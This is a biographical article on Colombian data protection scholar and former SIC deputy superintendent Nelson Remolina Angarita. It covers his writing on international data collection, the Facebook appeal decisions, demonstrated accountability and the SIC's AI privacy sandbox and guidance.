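# Nelson Remolina Angarita: career and work on data protection and artificial intelligence

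## Legal training and career at Universidad de los Andes

Nelson Remolina Angarita is a law professor at Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, Colombia. He works on data protection, electronic commerce and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. In 2001 he and other specialists set up the law faculty's technology-law group, GECTI (Grupo de Estudios en Internet, Comercio Electrónico, Telecomunicaciones e Informática). He was Colombia's deputy superintendent for data protection from October 2018 to 31 March 2022. He has since returned to the university, where he directs GECTI and a master's degree in law and technology.

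### The legal background

Article 15 of Colombia's 1991 Constitution gives everyone the right to know, update and correct the information that public and private bodies hold about them. Colombian lawyers call this right habeas data. The Constitutional Court defined it case by case from 1992 onwards, and in 1995 identified a person's power to authorise the storage, use and circulation of their own data as central to the right. Congress later passed Law 1266 of 2008, on commercial and financial data, and Law 1581 of 2012, on personal data generally. The detailed rules of *Ley 1581 de 2012* (2012) exempt databases used for national security, intelligence and journalism, among others, but the law's general principles still apply to them.

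Law 1581 places most duties on the controller (responsable del tratamiento), the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A shop that keeps a list of its customers is a controller, while a company that only stores the list for the shop is a processor and has narrower duties.

The SIC (Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio) enforces the law and also regulates markets. Data protection is one branch of its work. While Remolina headed that branch, another deputy superintendent, María Carolina Corcione, headed consumer protection, according to biographies that Universidad de los Andes published for a faculty event where both spoke.

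### Education

Remolina earned his law degree and a postgraduate specialisation in commercial law at Universidad de los Andes, and he holds a Master of Laws from the London School of Economics. Los Andes lists these degrees without years in *Nuestra Escuela de Posgrados y Educación Continua tienen nuevo director*.

In 2011, Remolina was still a doctoral student in legal sciences at Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Bogotá, according to the author's note in an article published that year. By April 2015 he was in Madrid to collect a research prize from the Spanish data protection agency for his thesis, as Universidad de los Andes reported in *Profesor Nelson Remolina brilló en España* (2015). Javeriana awarded him the doctorate summa cum laude and, in 2015, the medal of its Orden al Mérito Académico Javeriano for his results as a doctoral student.

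Universidad de los Andes' *Curso Computación en la nube* (2018), a course brochure, dates his research on data protection to 1993, long before his thesis. At that time, Colombian law on the subject consisted of one article of the Constitution and a few judgments. The European Union adopted its data protection directive in 1995, and Colombia passed Law 1581 in 2012.

He continued to work on commercial law. According to a short profile carried by the network Digitally Connected, he has written on electronic commerce and the dematerialisation of securities, the replacement of paper certificates with electronic records. This work is related to data protection, because a lawyer who asks whether an electronic record can replace a signed paper soon has to ask who keeps the record and what else they may do with the information in it.

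### University posts

Remolina joined the faculty in October 2001, according to *Nelson Remolina Angarita*, his entry in The Org, a directory of professional profiles. This is a secondary source, but the date fits the university's statement that he had been a full-time professor for 17 years when he left for the SIC in 2018. In those years he directed the undergraduate law programme for a time. He also directed the specialisation in commercial law in 2011 and still, or again, in 2018.

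On his return he became director of the faculty's School of Postgraduate and Continuing Education. Universidad de los Andes confirms the appointment in an undated notice that gives the end date of his government service, but only The Org gives his exact term as director, June 2022 to December 2023. The school then ran a doctorate and a research master's in law, seven professional master's degrees and eight specialisations, one of them taught in Cartagena.

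Universidad de los Andes names Remolina as the current director of the Maestría en Derecho, Tecnología y Sociedad Digital, the master's in law, technology and digital society. The Org dates his appointment to January 2025, when the degree was new. Its seven-year official licence is dated 29 October 2024, and the university advertised an intake for 4 August 2025. Students take 36 credits over three semesters of part-time study, partly online and partly in the classroom, and need not be lawyers. The university presents the degree as the product of more than twenty years of research and teaching by GECTI.

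María Lorena Flórez Rojas, who directed GECTI during Remolina's absence, wrote in a CV from that period that she had been designing a master's in law and technology, with university funding, since October 2021. That project probably became the present degree, in which case the faculty was already planning it while Remolina was at the SIC.

### GECTI

The Grupo de Estudios en internet, Comercio electrónico, Telecomunicaciones e Informática (GECTI) at Universidad de los Andes dates from 5 October 2001, the month Remolina joined the faculty. University sources differ on his role. He is listed as "Fundador y Director" (founder and director) in the 2018 brochure and as "cofundador" in the notice of his postgraduate appointment. The fullest account, on the group's own page, attributes GECTI to Remolina and "un grupo de expertos(as)" (a group of experts) in law and technology. Co-founder therefore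 seems more accurate, though colleagues clearly regard him as the person who got the group started.

One of those colleagues, Felipe Rubio Torres, a lawyer and member of the group, described how the project began in his foreword to *Derecho de las tecnologías y las tecnologías para el derecho* (2022), by Flórez Rojas, Cano Martínez and colleagues, a volume marking GECTI's twentieth anniversary. By his account, nobody planned the project in detail. Lawyers elsewhere had begun to discuss technology, but in Colombia it was hard to find anything on the subject that was not in English, so the group set out to fill the gap. In 2002 it published a first collection with the legal publisher Legis, on topics that included electronic documents, digital evidence, habeas data, online contracts, the taxation of electronic commerce and domain names. A second followed in 2003, with work on cybercrime, electronic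 government, video surveillance and state sovereignty on the internet.

The group also issues shorter papers, called the GECTI Documents. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court reviews a bill on a fundamental right before it becomes law, and citizens may comment. On 26 April 2011, Remolina sent the Court his observations on the bill that became Law 1581. He published them later that year as GECTI Document 13, *Observaciones constitucionales respecto de la futura ley de protección de datos personales* (Remolina Angarita, 2011). He thought most of the bill was constitutional but made thirteen requests, nearly all of them asking the Court to uphold a clause only under a specified interpretation.

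Remolina's main complaint was that the bill set out no duties for users. These are the people and organisations that obtain personal data from someone else's database and act on it, such as a lender who consults a credit file. He cited the bill's own definition of processing, which included use, and the Court's 1995 judgment, which had placed use within the core of habeas data. He argued that if the Constitution regulates use, then users must owe duties to the people whose data they use and face the same procedures and penalties as everyone else who handles the data.

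Two of his other requests concerned definitions. The Constitution mentions files as well as databases, so he asked the Court to extend the law to files; otherwise, the law might not cover a merchant's folders on customers. He also asked the Court to clarify who counted as the "controller". The 2008 law on financial data had instead distinguished the source, which supplies information, from the operator, which runs the database, and he asked whether "controller" covered both.

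The opinions in Remolina Angarita's paper are his own and, according to a note on its first page, do not commit the university or the members of GECTI, so the number on the cover should not be taken as a sign of a group position. The *Guía GECTI* of 2018, which he wrote with co-authors, is more closely associated with the group. It advises Latin American countries on applying demonstrated accountability (a controller's duty to be able to prove that it has taken effective measures to comply) when personal data go abroad. An English edition came out in 2019.

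GECTI's teaching is mostly short and practical. Its 2018 brochure describes a 24-hour course on cloud computing, held on Fridays and Saturdays from 14 to 29 September, just before Remolina took office. Remolina taught it with Yezid Donoso, head of the university's systems engineering department. The course covered cloud architecture and migration, contracts, the legal role of cloud providers and international data transfers, and was intended for people ranging from business owners to civil servants. Consultancy is the least visible part of GECTI's work. Flórez Rojas, who coordinated both GECTI and the commercial law specialisation from 2010 to 2014, lists preparing outside consultancies among her tasks there, along with training courses and events on data protection and electronic commerce.

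Flórez Rojas knew GECTI well before she directed it. Remolina had supervised her undergraduate thesis on the reversal of payments in electronic commerce. She returned to Los Andes after a master's in the Netherlands and a doctorate in Italy, and she dates her term as director from January 2019 to September 2022 (Flórez Rojas, 2024). Remolina's directory profile omits her term and lists him as founder and director without a break.

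A good part of the group's turn towards AI took place in that interval, under her. Between January 2020 and September 2022 she built an ethical and legal toolkit for AI projects in Colombia, with a web interface where teams can assess their own projects. She also coordinated the anniversary book, whose five chapters cover AI and unfair competition, the risks that algorithms pose to consumers, big data, regulatory sandboxes for financial technology, and the digital skills that lawyers now need for data protection law. Remolina wrote none of the chapters, and the foreword lists him as the group's previous director.

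Flórez Rojas moved to the University of Groningen in December 2022. Remolina is director again. Universidad de los Andes calls him director in its report of an American prize for a paper he co-wrote on international data transfers, and in the more recent notice that also names him as head of the master's. The group's events now regularly cover AI. At Universidad de los Andes' *XXIII Jornadas GECTI*, its 23rd conference, the opening lecture was on AI and intellectual property, and one of the three panels, which included an adviser from the SIC's data protection branch, covered AI in the courts, schools and data protection. At another event, according to Universidad de los Andes, Remolina and students from GECTI's research seminar discussed whether to regulate neurorights, proposed rights to protect the brain and its data.

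### The Ciro Angarita Barón Observatory

Remolina also founded the Observatorio Ciro Angarita Barón, a smaller and more combative organisation that follows data protection in Colombia. He started it on 17 January 2008, before the country had either of its two data protection statutes. It is named after the Constitutional Court judge who wrote judgment T-414 of 1992. At a conference recorded in Universidad Externado de Colombia's *10 años de la ley de protección de datos* (2024), the host described that judgment as the first on privacy and the right to information, and as a forerunner of Law 1581. Castro Vergara and Torres's survey of the judge's work, *Derecho de familia de la obra del magistrado Ciro Angarita Baron* (2018), lists a second habeas data ruling, T-022 of 1993.

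The observatory's website gathers Colombian and international material, academic writing and a data protection journal. Remolina wrote most of the blog. Some posts on Observatorio Ciro Angarita Barón explain an issue to general readers. In December 2016 he wrote about the right to be forgotten, a person's claim to have old information about them removed or made harder to find. He argued for judging it case by case instead of demonising or sanctifying it. Two months later he wrote about how companies benefit from the national register of databases.

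Other posts criticized the regulator. In October 2017 he called on the Colombian authority, the SIC, to add verifiable measures to its accountability guide to protect Colombians whose data leave the country. In April 2018 he urged data protection authorities worldwide to investigate Facebook. Between these two posts, Observatorio Ciro Angarita Barón carries an undated one reporting that the authority had blocked the observatory on Twitter, which is the observatory's own account of the dispute. A year after requesting changes to the guide, Remolina was head of the SIC branch responsible for it.

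The observatory now looks dormant. In November 2025, the latest post on its website was from July 2022. An older copy of the site lists the 2019 English edition of the accountability guide first among recent articles. The 2018 brochure lists Remolina as the observatory's director. The notice of his postgraduate appointment describes him only as its founder, and the biography with his present post doesn't mention the observatory.

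## Writing on data protection and data collected across borders

Remolina came to data protection from commercial law, and his early publications were still partly about commercial law. In 2002 he edited GECTI's first collection and contributed a chapter of more than seventy pages on data protection in Colombia and abroad. His chapter in the 2003 collection covered credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of who pays their debts, and the data protection bills that Congress had received before and after the 1991 Constitution.

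Remolina Angarita had widened his subject by 2005. In *Data Protection*, published that year, he treated the misuse of technology to process personal data as a threat to human rights, and discussed electronic government and Colombian case law. In 2010 he published a long chapter on the contract clauses companies use for international data transfers when the receiving country's law offers too little protection. The same year he asked whether Colombia's own law offered enough.

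### Colombia and the European standard

Under the European directive then in force, companies could send personal data freely only to countries with an "adequate" level of protection, meaning one at least comparable to Europe's. The rule was meant to prevent data havens, which attract business because they don't regulate the use of personal data. In early 2010 Argentina was the only Latin American country the European Commission had recognised as adequate. Recognition mattered commercially, for example to call centres that wanted to serve European customers.

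Remolina-Angarita (2010) examined whether Colombia qualified in *¿Tiene Colombia un nivel adecuado de protección de datos personales*. He read the Commission's opinions and decisions since 1999 on Switzerland, Hungary, Argentina, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Jersey and the Faroe Islands, and drew up from them the minimum content a country's law needed. He then compared this minimum with Law 1266 of 2008, Colombia's only data protection statute at the time.

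Remolina concluded that Colombia did not qualify. The Constitutional Court had read Law 1266 as covering only information about whether people pay their debts, so the country had no general data protection law. He argued that Law 1266 would have failed even as a general law, because it had no rules on sensitive data such as health or religion, gave people no right to object to the use of their data, and did not protect them against decisions made by a computer system alone. He considered the last gap serious because organisations increasingly judge people by the information held about them in databases, which may be wrong or out of date.

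He was most critical of the rule on sending data abroad. Law 1266 left it to the operator of the database to check that a foreign recipient offered sufficient guarantees. He pointed out that the operator earns its money by selling data and that the foreign recipient is a potential customer. The Constitutional Court had tried to limit the danger by having the two supervisory agencies set criteria for the check, but neither had done so by February 2010.

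Remolina assessed only Colombia's written law. He expressly left out whether the country had a proper supervisory authority and whether its legal remedies worked. The omission doesn't affect his conclusion, because the written law itself fell short, but a favourable conclusion would have needed much more evidence.

He recommended a new general statute. That November he sent the Senate *Propuestas para mejorar y aprobar el proyecto de ley estatutaria* (2010), a GECTI Document with suggestions for the bill that became Law 1581. Its stated aim was again an adequate level of protection. After Congress passed the law, he published a commentary on it, *Tratamiento de datos personales: aproximación internacional y comentarios a la Ley 1581 de 2012* (2013). The new law filled several of the gaps he had listed. It regulates sensitive data and prohibits transfers to countries without adequate protection.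 The SIC, rather than the exporting company, sets the standard for adequacy.

One remaining gap, which Remolina had noticed in 2010, concerned the data that sites such as Google and Facebook gather every day from millions of people of many nationalities. He set the subject aside in a footnote to the adequacy article, but in the conclusions he urged Congress to go further than the European model and write rules for it.

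### From international transfer to international collection

The international collection of personal data became the subject of Remolina's doctoral thesis, *Tratamiento de información personal*, which won the Spanish data protection agency's research prize for 2014. According to Universidad de los Andes, the agency's director said the jury had particularly valued the work's originality because it provided theoretical tools for studying international collection. Spain's official state publisher, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, published the book in April 2015 as *Recolección internacional de datos personales: un reto del mundo post-internet*, and Remolina launched it in Madrid when he collected the prize.

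The thesis is based on a distinction between two ways personal data leave a country. One is an international transfer, as when a woman in Bogotá books a flight with a Colombian airline and the airline sends its customer file to a call centre abroad. The airline held her data in Colombia first, and Law 1581 binds it as controller. If it sends the file to a country without adequate protection, the SIC knows to investigate the airline.

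If she types her name, date of birth and telephone number into the registration form of a social network with no office in Colombia, her details go directly to the company abroad. This is called international collection. A Colombian company that asked for the same details would have to tell her why it wanted them, get her authorisation first, keep them secure and answer her requests to see or correct them. She needs that protection just as much when the company is foreign.

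The rules on transfers cannot supply them, because those rules impose duties on an exporter and here there isn't one. Remolina Angarita's *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana* uses the definition in the region's 2017 model rules, under which an exporter is a person or body, located in a state, that carries out international transfers. In practice exporters are controllers and processors, and the woman in Bogotá is neither. The rules exist to protect her, so it would make no sense to hold her responsible for checking California's data protection law.

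Article 2 of Law 1581 limits the law to processing carried out in Colombian territory and to foreign controllers whom international rules or treaties place under Colombian law. On 24 November 2014 the SIC's legal office therefore concluded that the agency had no power to investigate how Facebook handled personal data. It reasoned that the social networks had no domicile in Colombia, so they did not collect or use the data there.

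That reasoning is questionable because a company can collect data outside the country where it is domiciled, and the woman is in Bogotá when she fills in the form. The SIC could have held that at least the collection took place in Colombia. It chose the narrower reading, and while that reading stood, Colombians could not take complaints about foreign social networks to their own data protection authority.

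### The bills of 2015 and 2016

Senator Jaime Amin quoted the SIC's opinion in the explanatory memorandum to Congreso de Colombia's *Proyecto de Ley 106 de 2015 Senado* (2015), a bill to reverse the opinion's effect. He thanked GECTI, and Remolina in particular, for help with the draft, and acknowledged that it followed Remolina's new book. The memorandum is therefore a good guide to the remedy Remolina wanted, though the bill was Amin's.

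The remedy was to make the law depend on where the person is instead of where the company is. One clause would have applied Law 1581 to any controller or processor outside Colombia that collects, stores or uses, through the internet or any other means, the data of people who live or are located in the country. Another would have let the SIC supervise and investigate these foreign organisations and order corrective measures, with the same powers it already had over Colombian ones. In the example, the social network would have the same duties to the woman as a Colombian company, and she could complain to the SIC.

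Much of the memorandum is about the scale of the problem. A table from the thesis lists just over three billion internet users in mid-2014 as potential international collectors, since anyone online can gather information about other people. About 39 per cent of countries had a general data protection law, including 96 per cent of those in Europe, 29 per cent in the Americas and 21 per cent in Africa. The number of users is an upper limit, because most people who go online never build a database about anybody. The memorandum also cites a 2015 study by European regulators that better indicates what happens in practice. It found 16,555 cookies on 478 websites, nearly 35 per site. Cookies are small files that a site places on a visitor's device, often to track what she does, so the woman in Bogotá may be giving away data before she types anything.

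The bill relied on a 2001 Constitutional Court judgment, C-1147, for constitutional support. The Court held that people keep their constitutional rights when they go online, and that it is the legislature's role to act where new technology makes existing rules ineffective. The judgment supports the bill's aim but doesn't settle the question of jurisdiction, because the case concerned a tax provision on websites of Colombian origin, and the difficulty with Facebook was that it was not Colombian.

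The proposed scope was also very wide. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, applies to companies outside the Union when they offer goods or services to people in it or monitor their behaviour there. The Colombian bill had no such conditions. Read literally, it would have covered a hobbyist in Finland whose newsletter had one subscriber in Medellín, and a hotel in Lima that took a booking from a tourist passing through Bogotá. The SIC could have chosen to pursue only the large platforms, but the bill did not require this.

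A bill with the same title, number 91 of 2016, came before Congress that year, which suggests that the first one had failed. This time the Colombian newspaper *El Tiempo* published an editorial on 21 November about the "controversial right to be forgotten", and other reports claimed that the bill would revive that right. Remolina Angarita (2016) published a reply two days later. The clauses of the 2015 bill concerned which companies the law covers and what the SIC may do about them, and created no new right to have information removed. Critics still had some reason to worry, because Law 1581 already lets people ask for the deletion of their data in some circumstances, and extending the law to foreign search engines and platforms would let people make those requests to them too.

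### Enforcement against a company with no local presence

Even a well-drafted law of this kind can be hard to enforce against companies abroad. The SIC can collect a fine from a Bogotá airline, but a company with no office, staff or bank account in Colombia may ignore the fine, and a foreign court may decline to help. None of the 2015 bill's four articles required foreign companies to appoint a representative in Colombia or provided for cooperation with authorities abroad.

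Remolina's proposals in the book go beyond the bill. In an English summary on Habeas Data Colombia, the website of the observatory he founded, he groups them into changes to national law, international rules and cooperation, reforms to data protection authorities, education and technology. He concedes that none of them is sufficient alone, but argues that states should not wait for a treaty. He considers a treaty that binds every country unlikely because governments disagree too much about how to weigh human rights against business and their own interests. In his view, national regulators should use the powers they have, because even a small step makes the internet less of a "paradise of impunity".

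This is a good reason to begin with national law, but it does not explain how to make an unwilling company obey. The difficulty probably varies by company. A platform with millions of Colombian users has a market and a reputation to protect, and probably some advertising business in the country, so it may comply even with an order that no court could enforce against it. An obscure site that sells stolen contact lists has no such incentive, and a wider Law 1581 would do little about it. Remolina later worked on the problem as a regulator, heading the SIC branch that issued orders to foreign platforms.

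### The proposed Inter-American convention

A treaty, unlike national law, can oblige a foreign authority to help. In 2024 Remolina, Luca Belli, Ana Brian, Jonathan Mendoza and Pablo Palazzi proposed an Inter-American Convention on informational self-determination and the processing and circulation of personal data. Informational self-determination means a person's control over their own data, and the Colombian Constitutional Court has long used the term as a synonym for habeas data. Remolina had known Palazzi's and Brian's work for years, and his 2010 article cites books by both. Palazzi, an Argentine specialist, had written on international transfers for GECTI's 2003 collection and worked with Remolina on an online privacy survey in late 2013.

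The convention is a proposal by five specialists and binds no state. Remolina reprinted it as an annex of more than thirty pages to his report for SEGIB (Secretaría General Iberoamericana), which serves the 22 Ibero-American states. A regional treaty would need fewer governments to agree than the worldwide one he had thought unlikely in 2015, but it would still bind only the countries that ratified it. For the woman in Bogotá, much would depend on the United States, where many of the largest platforms are based.

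Brian has also taken the argument to the United Nations, as its special rapporteur on the right to privacy. According to apd.cat's *The UN warns*, she told states that billions of internet users can gather data about people in other countries and that existing rules do not adequately cover the risk. She called for a global treaty on international data collection and recommended that countries meanwhile extend their data protection laws beyond their borders. Her proposal combines Remolina's national remedy with the worldwide agreement he had doubted. Her advocacy has brought the idea a much larger audience, but she is his co-author, so it is not an independent endorsement.

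Remolina also proposed a chapter on international collection for the Ibero-American Standards, the model rules that the region's data protection authorities publish through their network, the RIPD (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos). Recital 21 in the preamble to RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos*, approved in Cartagena on 26 May 2026, notes that an organisation can gather data on millions of people over the internet without being domiciled in their country, and that this should not prevent the effective protection of their rights. The passage is very close to his argument, but the idea was common enough by then that the wording alone does not prove his influence. A recital gives the reasons for a set of rules and imposes no duties. The Standards as a whole are guidance, so a company abroad would have no duty to the woman in Bogotá under them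 until Colombia wrote one into its own law.

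## Accountability and the AI sandbox at the data protection authority, 2018 to 2022

### The office and its powers

On 23 October 2018, Andrés Barreto González, the superintendent in charge of the SIC, swore in Remolina as deputy superintendent for data protection, along with five other deputies. Remolina had also applied for the post of superintendent in the Presidency's call for candidates, according to the SIC's *Superintendente de Industria y Comercio posesiona a los seis Superintendentes Delegados* (2018).

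Law 1581 gives the SIC its data protection powers and requires it to use them through this deputy's office. The SIC can investigate a company with or without a complaint, order changes to how the company handles data, and issue general instructions. It can also fine a private company up to 2,000 times the monthly minimum wage, suspend its processing for up to six months, or permanently close an operation that uses sensitive data. The SIC cannot punish public bodies and must refer them to the Procuraduría, which disciplines officials.

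A directorate under the deputy usually investigates a case and issues the order, and the deputy decides the appeal. Remolina's own part in the SIC's cases is therefore clearest in the appeal decisions.

The office has limited independence from the government. The SIC belongs to the commerce ministry, and the Constitutional Court has described the SIC's data protection powers as those of technical bodies attached to the executive. The notice of Remolina's appointment listed equity, legality and entrepreneurship, the themes of President Iván Duque's government, as the new deputies' agenda. This doesn't show that any minister interfered in a case. The government would be most tempted to interfere when the state itself misuses data, but the SIC has no power to punish in those cases. Remolina addressed the independence of such authorities again in his later recommendations.

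### Facebook's appeals

On 1 November 2018, nine days after Remolina took office, the SIC told Facebook Inc. that it was under investigation. The case followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app called thisisyourdigitallife had gathered data on its users and their Facebook friends. Facebook's Irish company reported that 74 people in Colombia had installed the app and that it might have reached the data of 146,697 others. The SIC's summary of Facebook's appeal lists no objection to Remolina's impartiality, although he had publicly called for an investigation of the company in April 2018.

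On 24 January 2019, the directorate ordered Facebook Inc., Facebook Ireland and Facebook Colombia to strengthen the security of Colombian users' data, give users simpler control over which data apps could access, and stop outside developers from taking data without consent. An independent auditor had to certify the result within four months of the order becoming final and then every year for five years.

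Facebook Inc. appealed on the ground that it was an American company with no activity in Colombia. Remolina, then deputy superintendent, rejected the appeal on 1 April 2020 in the SIC's *Resolución Número 12192 de 2020* (2020). He reasoned that Facebook collects data through cookies it places on devices in Colombia, and so processes data on Colombian territory, where Law 1581 applies. In 2014 the SIC's legal office had reached the opposite conclusion about the same company under the same article. The new interpretation achieved what the bills of 2015 and 2016 had sought.

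The resolution applies the law to anyone, wherever they are domiciled, who collects data in Colombia by any physical or electronic means, not only through cookies. An ordinary registration form would presumably count as such a means, so the SIC's reading of the law is nearly as broad as the failed bills.

The resolution also contains several pages on the nature of cyberspace. Their footnotes give October 2014 as the access date for the online sources cited, more than five years before the decision and six months before Remolina published his book on international collection. He or his staff probably adapted these pages from his academic work.

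Facebook Colombia had appealed separately, and the SIC had confirmed the order against it on 13 February 2020. According to the SIC's *Superindustria ratifica que Facebook Colombia debe fortalecer medidas de seguridad* (2020), the subsidiary sells advertising that depends on data its American parent collects, so the two share responsibility for processing that data. The SIC could therefore act against a company in Colombia, which eased the problem of enforcing Colombian law abroad. Facebook Colombia had until 14 June 2020 to comply.

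Both companies lost their appeals, and Facebook Inc. could not appeal further within the SIC. The appeal decisions did not establish whether Facebook's security had improved. The SIC later opened a new investigation into a reported leak of data from 533 million accounts worldwide, though a leak alone would not prove that Facebook had disobeyed the order.

### Demonstrated accountability

Facebook also argued that the SIC had not proved that Facebook's security was inadequate. The SIC's reply relied on demonstrated accountability, the idea that connects most of its work in these years. Under Decree 1377 of 2013, controllers must be able to show, when the SIC asks, that they have implemented appropriate and effective measures to comply with Law 1581, so they need evidence that their measures work.

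This is more than formal compliance. Suppose a shop copies its privacy policy from a competitor, but former employees can still open its customer files. The shop has the required document but cannot show that it protects anyone's data, so it fails the test even if nobody has misused the files.

Liability for harm requires a loss, so a customer who seeks compensation after a leak must have suffered one, but the SIC can ask for evidence of good practice before anything goes wrong. Good records also help a careful shop that suffers a theft, because the decree requires the SIC to take account of the measures it has verified when it considers a penalty.

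In the Facebook case, the company maintained that the app's developer had passed on only American users' data. The SIC doubted this, but held that it could issue a preventive order even if there was no victim. It also held that Facebook had to prove its security measures worked. It cited two weaknesses in them: stolen access tokens, which could let an intruder take over accounts, and a fault that had exposed the photographs of about 5.6 million users to outside developers in September 2018. The SIC also relied on the work of authorities in eight other countries.

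Facebook objected that much of this evidence came from press reports and foreign cases about other events. The objection has some merit, because a regulator that can place the whole burden of proof on the company can order changes without first finding a fault in Colombia. The SIC answered that an order is not a penalty and so doesn't require the procedure for penalties. The legal distinction is clear, but annual audits for five years are still a burden, and the SIC can punish a company that ignores an order.

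In 2019 the SIC published guides on electronic commerce, marketing and advertising, and accountability in international transfers. Remolina had written about the last of these subjects in an October 2017 post for the Observatorio Ciro Angarita Barón. All three guides recommend privacy by design and by default, which means building data protection into a system before it operates and making the least intrusive settings standard. They also recommend a privacy impact assessment, a written study of what a project will do with personal data, the risks to people and the remedies.

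The guides are advice, but the SIC's order required Facebook to produce similar evidence. Facebook had to keep a written security programme and test it periodically, have written impact assessments ready for inspection, set up a procedure for reporting breaches, and bring its contracts with developers into line with Colombian law. It also had to supply the independent certificate, from a firm of its choice. The order required the firm to have no conflicts of interest, but a certifier that depends on its client for future work may still be lenient.

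### The Ibero-American recommendations on AI

The SIC dates its work on personal data in AI to 18 March 2019. On 21 June that year, the RIPD's member authorities approved two documents on the subject in Naucalpan de Juárez, Mexico. The more general one is *General Recommendations for the Processing of Personal Data in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to a summary by JD Supra, a legal news service, its ten recommendations for developers include following local law, assessing the impact on privacy, designing for privacy, ethics and security, putting accountability into practice, checking data quality and using anonymisation tools.

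The companion document, the RIPD's *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019), explains how each of the network's 2017 model rules applies to an AI project. On fairness, it advises organisations to monitor a model constantly for bias and never to deceive people about whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. On transparency, it asks for a plain account of how a model works, including how it weighs and correlates data, but does not require organisations to disclose or fully explain the algorithm.

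The RIPD's guidance on consent is less demanding than Colombian law. It accepts tacit consent, where a person has seen a privacy notice and not objected, as long as national law allows it. Colombia's Law 1581 requires prior, express and informed consent, so a Colombian company that followed only the regional guidance could break the law.

The SIC has stated that it "led and contributed to" the drafting of the general recommendations, and Remolina, who headed its data protection branch at the time, may well have taken part. But there is no good basis for naming him as the author of either the general recommendations or the companion. A library record lists the network as the author of the general recommendations, and the companion credits the member bodies that approved it after a public consultation. Ecuador's data protection authority, SPDP (2026), still cites the general recommendations.

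### The AI sandbox

The SIC's next AI project was a regulatory sandbox, a temporary arrangement in which an organisation develops a project under a regulator's guidance. The SIC published a first version of the rules for comment on 4 November 2020, received 77 comments in 17 submissions, and replied to them on 2 February 2021. The final rules are in its *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in Artificial Intelligence projects*, dated April 2021. A presidential office for economic affairs and digital transformation gave technical guidance, but the SIC alone controlled how the sandbox would run.

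Colombian companies, foreign companies and public bodies could apply. A project had to use AI and personal data, and concern electronic commerce, advertising or marketing. It also had to be at the design stage, with no processing of personal data under way. The SIC could choose one project, several, all or none. It offered free legal advice and monitoring for at least a year, starting in July 2021.

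The design-stage rule follows from the idea of privacy by design, and changing a plan costs a company less than changing a working product. Some sandboxes in other fields relax the law for participants. The SIC's did not, but a project that has not yet processed personal data doesn't need an exemption, so the rule also avoided a legal difficulty.

The SIC did not explicitly say why it limited the sandbox to commerce and advertising. A likely reason is that it had issued guides on both fields in 2019 and had criteria ready to apply. The limit excluded AI systems used to decide who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment, where a mistake can harm a person much more than a badly chosen advertisement can.

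An online shop that sells groceries and medicines, for example, might want a system to recommend products. It would apply to the sandbox while the system is still a plan. It may already hold years of customers' orders, but it must not yet have fed them into the system. If the SIC selects the project, the SIC and the shop agree in writing on a timetable and each side's responsibilities.

The shop then writes its impact assessment, listing the data it wants, such as past orders, searches and delivery addresses, and the risks of using it. A customer who buys glucose test strips probably has diabetes or lives with someone who does, and a recommendation on a shared computer could reveal this to the rest of the household. The shop might therefore exclude medicines, remove names and addresses from the training data, and leave recommendations off until a customer turns them on. The deputy superintendent's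 office comments in written reports. The shop can reject the advice, but it would be wise to record why, because it will need the assessment and the reports as evidence if the SIC investigates.

The rules confined the sandbox to the design phase, which was a weakness because some problems appear only when a system runs on real data. For example, the shop's software might learn to detect pregnancy from purchases of ordinary groceries, although nobody designed it to. SIC staff could warn of this risk but could not test for it.

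A regulator that has advised a project may also be reluctant to punish it later, since a penalty would suggest that its advice was poor. The SIC's rules partly address this problem. The advice is not binding, and participants must obey the law during and after the project. In any later investigation, the SIC will examine whether they met the standard of accountability, so a company could not defend itself simply by showing that it had taken part.

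This preserves the SIC's power to punish, but the SIC may be less willing to use it. The expected benefits listed in the rules include lower legal risk for companies and greater public trust in a product because the authority was involved. The SIC was therefore lending its reputation to the participants. The deputy's office that oversaw the advice would also hear an appeal against any penalty. Separate staff for advice and investigation would have reduced the conflict, but the rules did not provide for this.

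There seems to be no public record of how many projects took part or what their results were. The SIC entered the sandbox for an international privacy award, but entries closed on 14 June, before the advice was due to start, so the SIC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2021 Entry Form* (2021) describes only the sandbox's aims. One was to test in practice whether Colombia should add privacy by design to Law 1581, which does not mention it. Without published results, the sandbox offers little evidence on that question. Remolina left office before the planned first year ended.

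### Circular 002 of 2024

On 21 August 2024, more than two years after Remolina left, the SIC issued instructions on AI to every organisation it supervises for data protection. The SIC's *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), known as Circular 002, names Grenfieth Sierra and Alejandro Londoño as its drafters and does not credit Remolina. Superintendent Cielo Elainne Rusinque Urrego signed it.

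Much of the circular nonetheless follows the sandbox rules. It describes privacy by design as a way of meeting the duty of demonstrated accountability, in nearly the same words. It also sets the same minimum contents for an impact assessment and lists the same security failures to prevent. The drafters evidently worked from the SIC's existing texts, which shows continuity within the institution but does not make Remolina a co-author.

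The SIC suggested an impact assessment in the sandbox rules, but the circular requires one when an AI product is likely to put people at high risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie also reads the instructions as mandatory in *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024), although its summary omits the high-risk condition. The circular covers all sectors, including the lenders and employers that the sandbox left out.

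The circular's substantive requirements also go further than the sandbox rules. Organisations must weigh whether the processing is suitable, necessary, reasonable and proportionate. If they are uncertain about potential harm that could be serious and irreversible, they must take precautions or not process the data. Personal data that anyone can see on the internet are not automatically free to use, which matters to companies that collect web pages to train AI models.

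For training, the SIC requires mathematical techniques that prevent anyone from identifying the people behind the data. It suggests differential privacy, which allows analysis of a group without revealing information about any individual in it. The online shop could use differential privacy to learn which products people tend to buy together. To make recommendations to a particular customer, it would still need to know her orders, so it would also need her consent and secure records.

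In a later document, the SIC examined how well Colombia's data protection rules address AI and recommended updating them. OlarteMoure's *Personal Data Protection Framework in Relation to AI* summarises the document.

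## Proposals on artificial intelligence and neurotechnology since 2022

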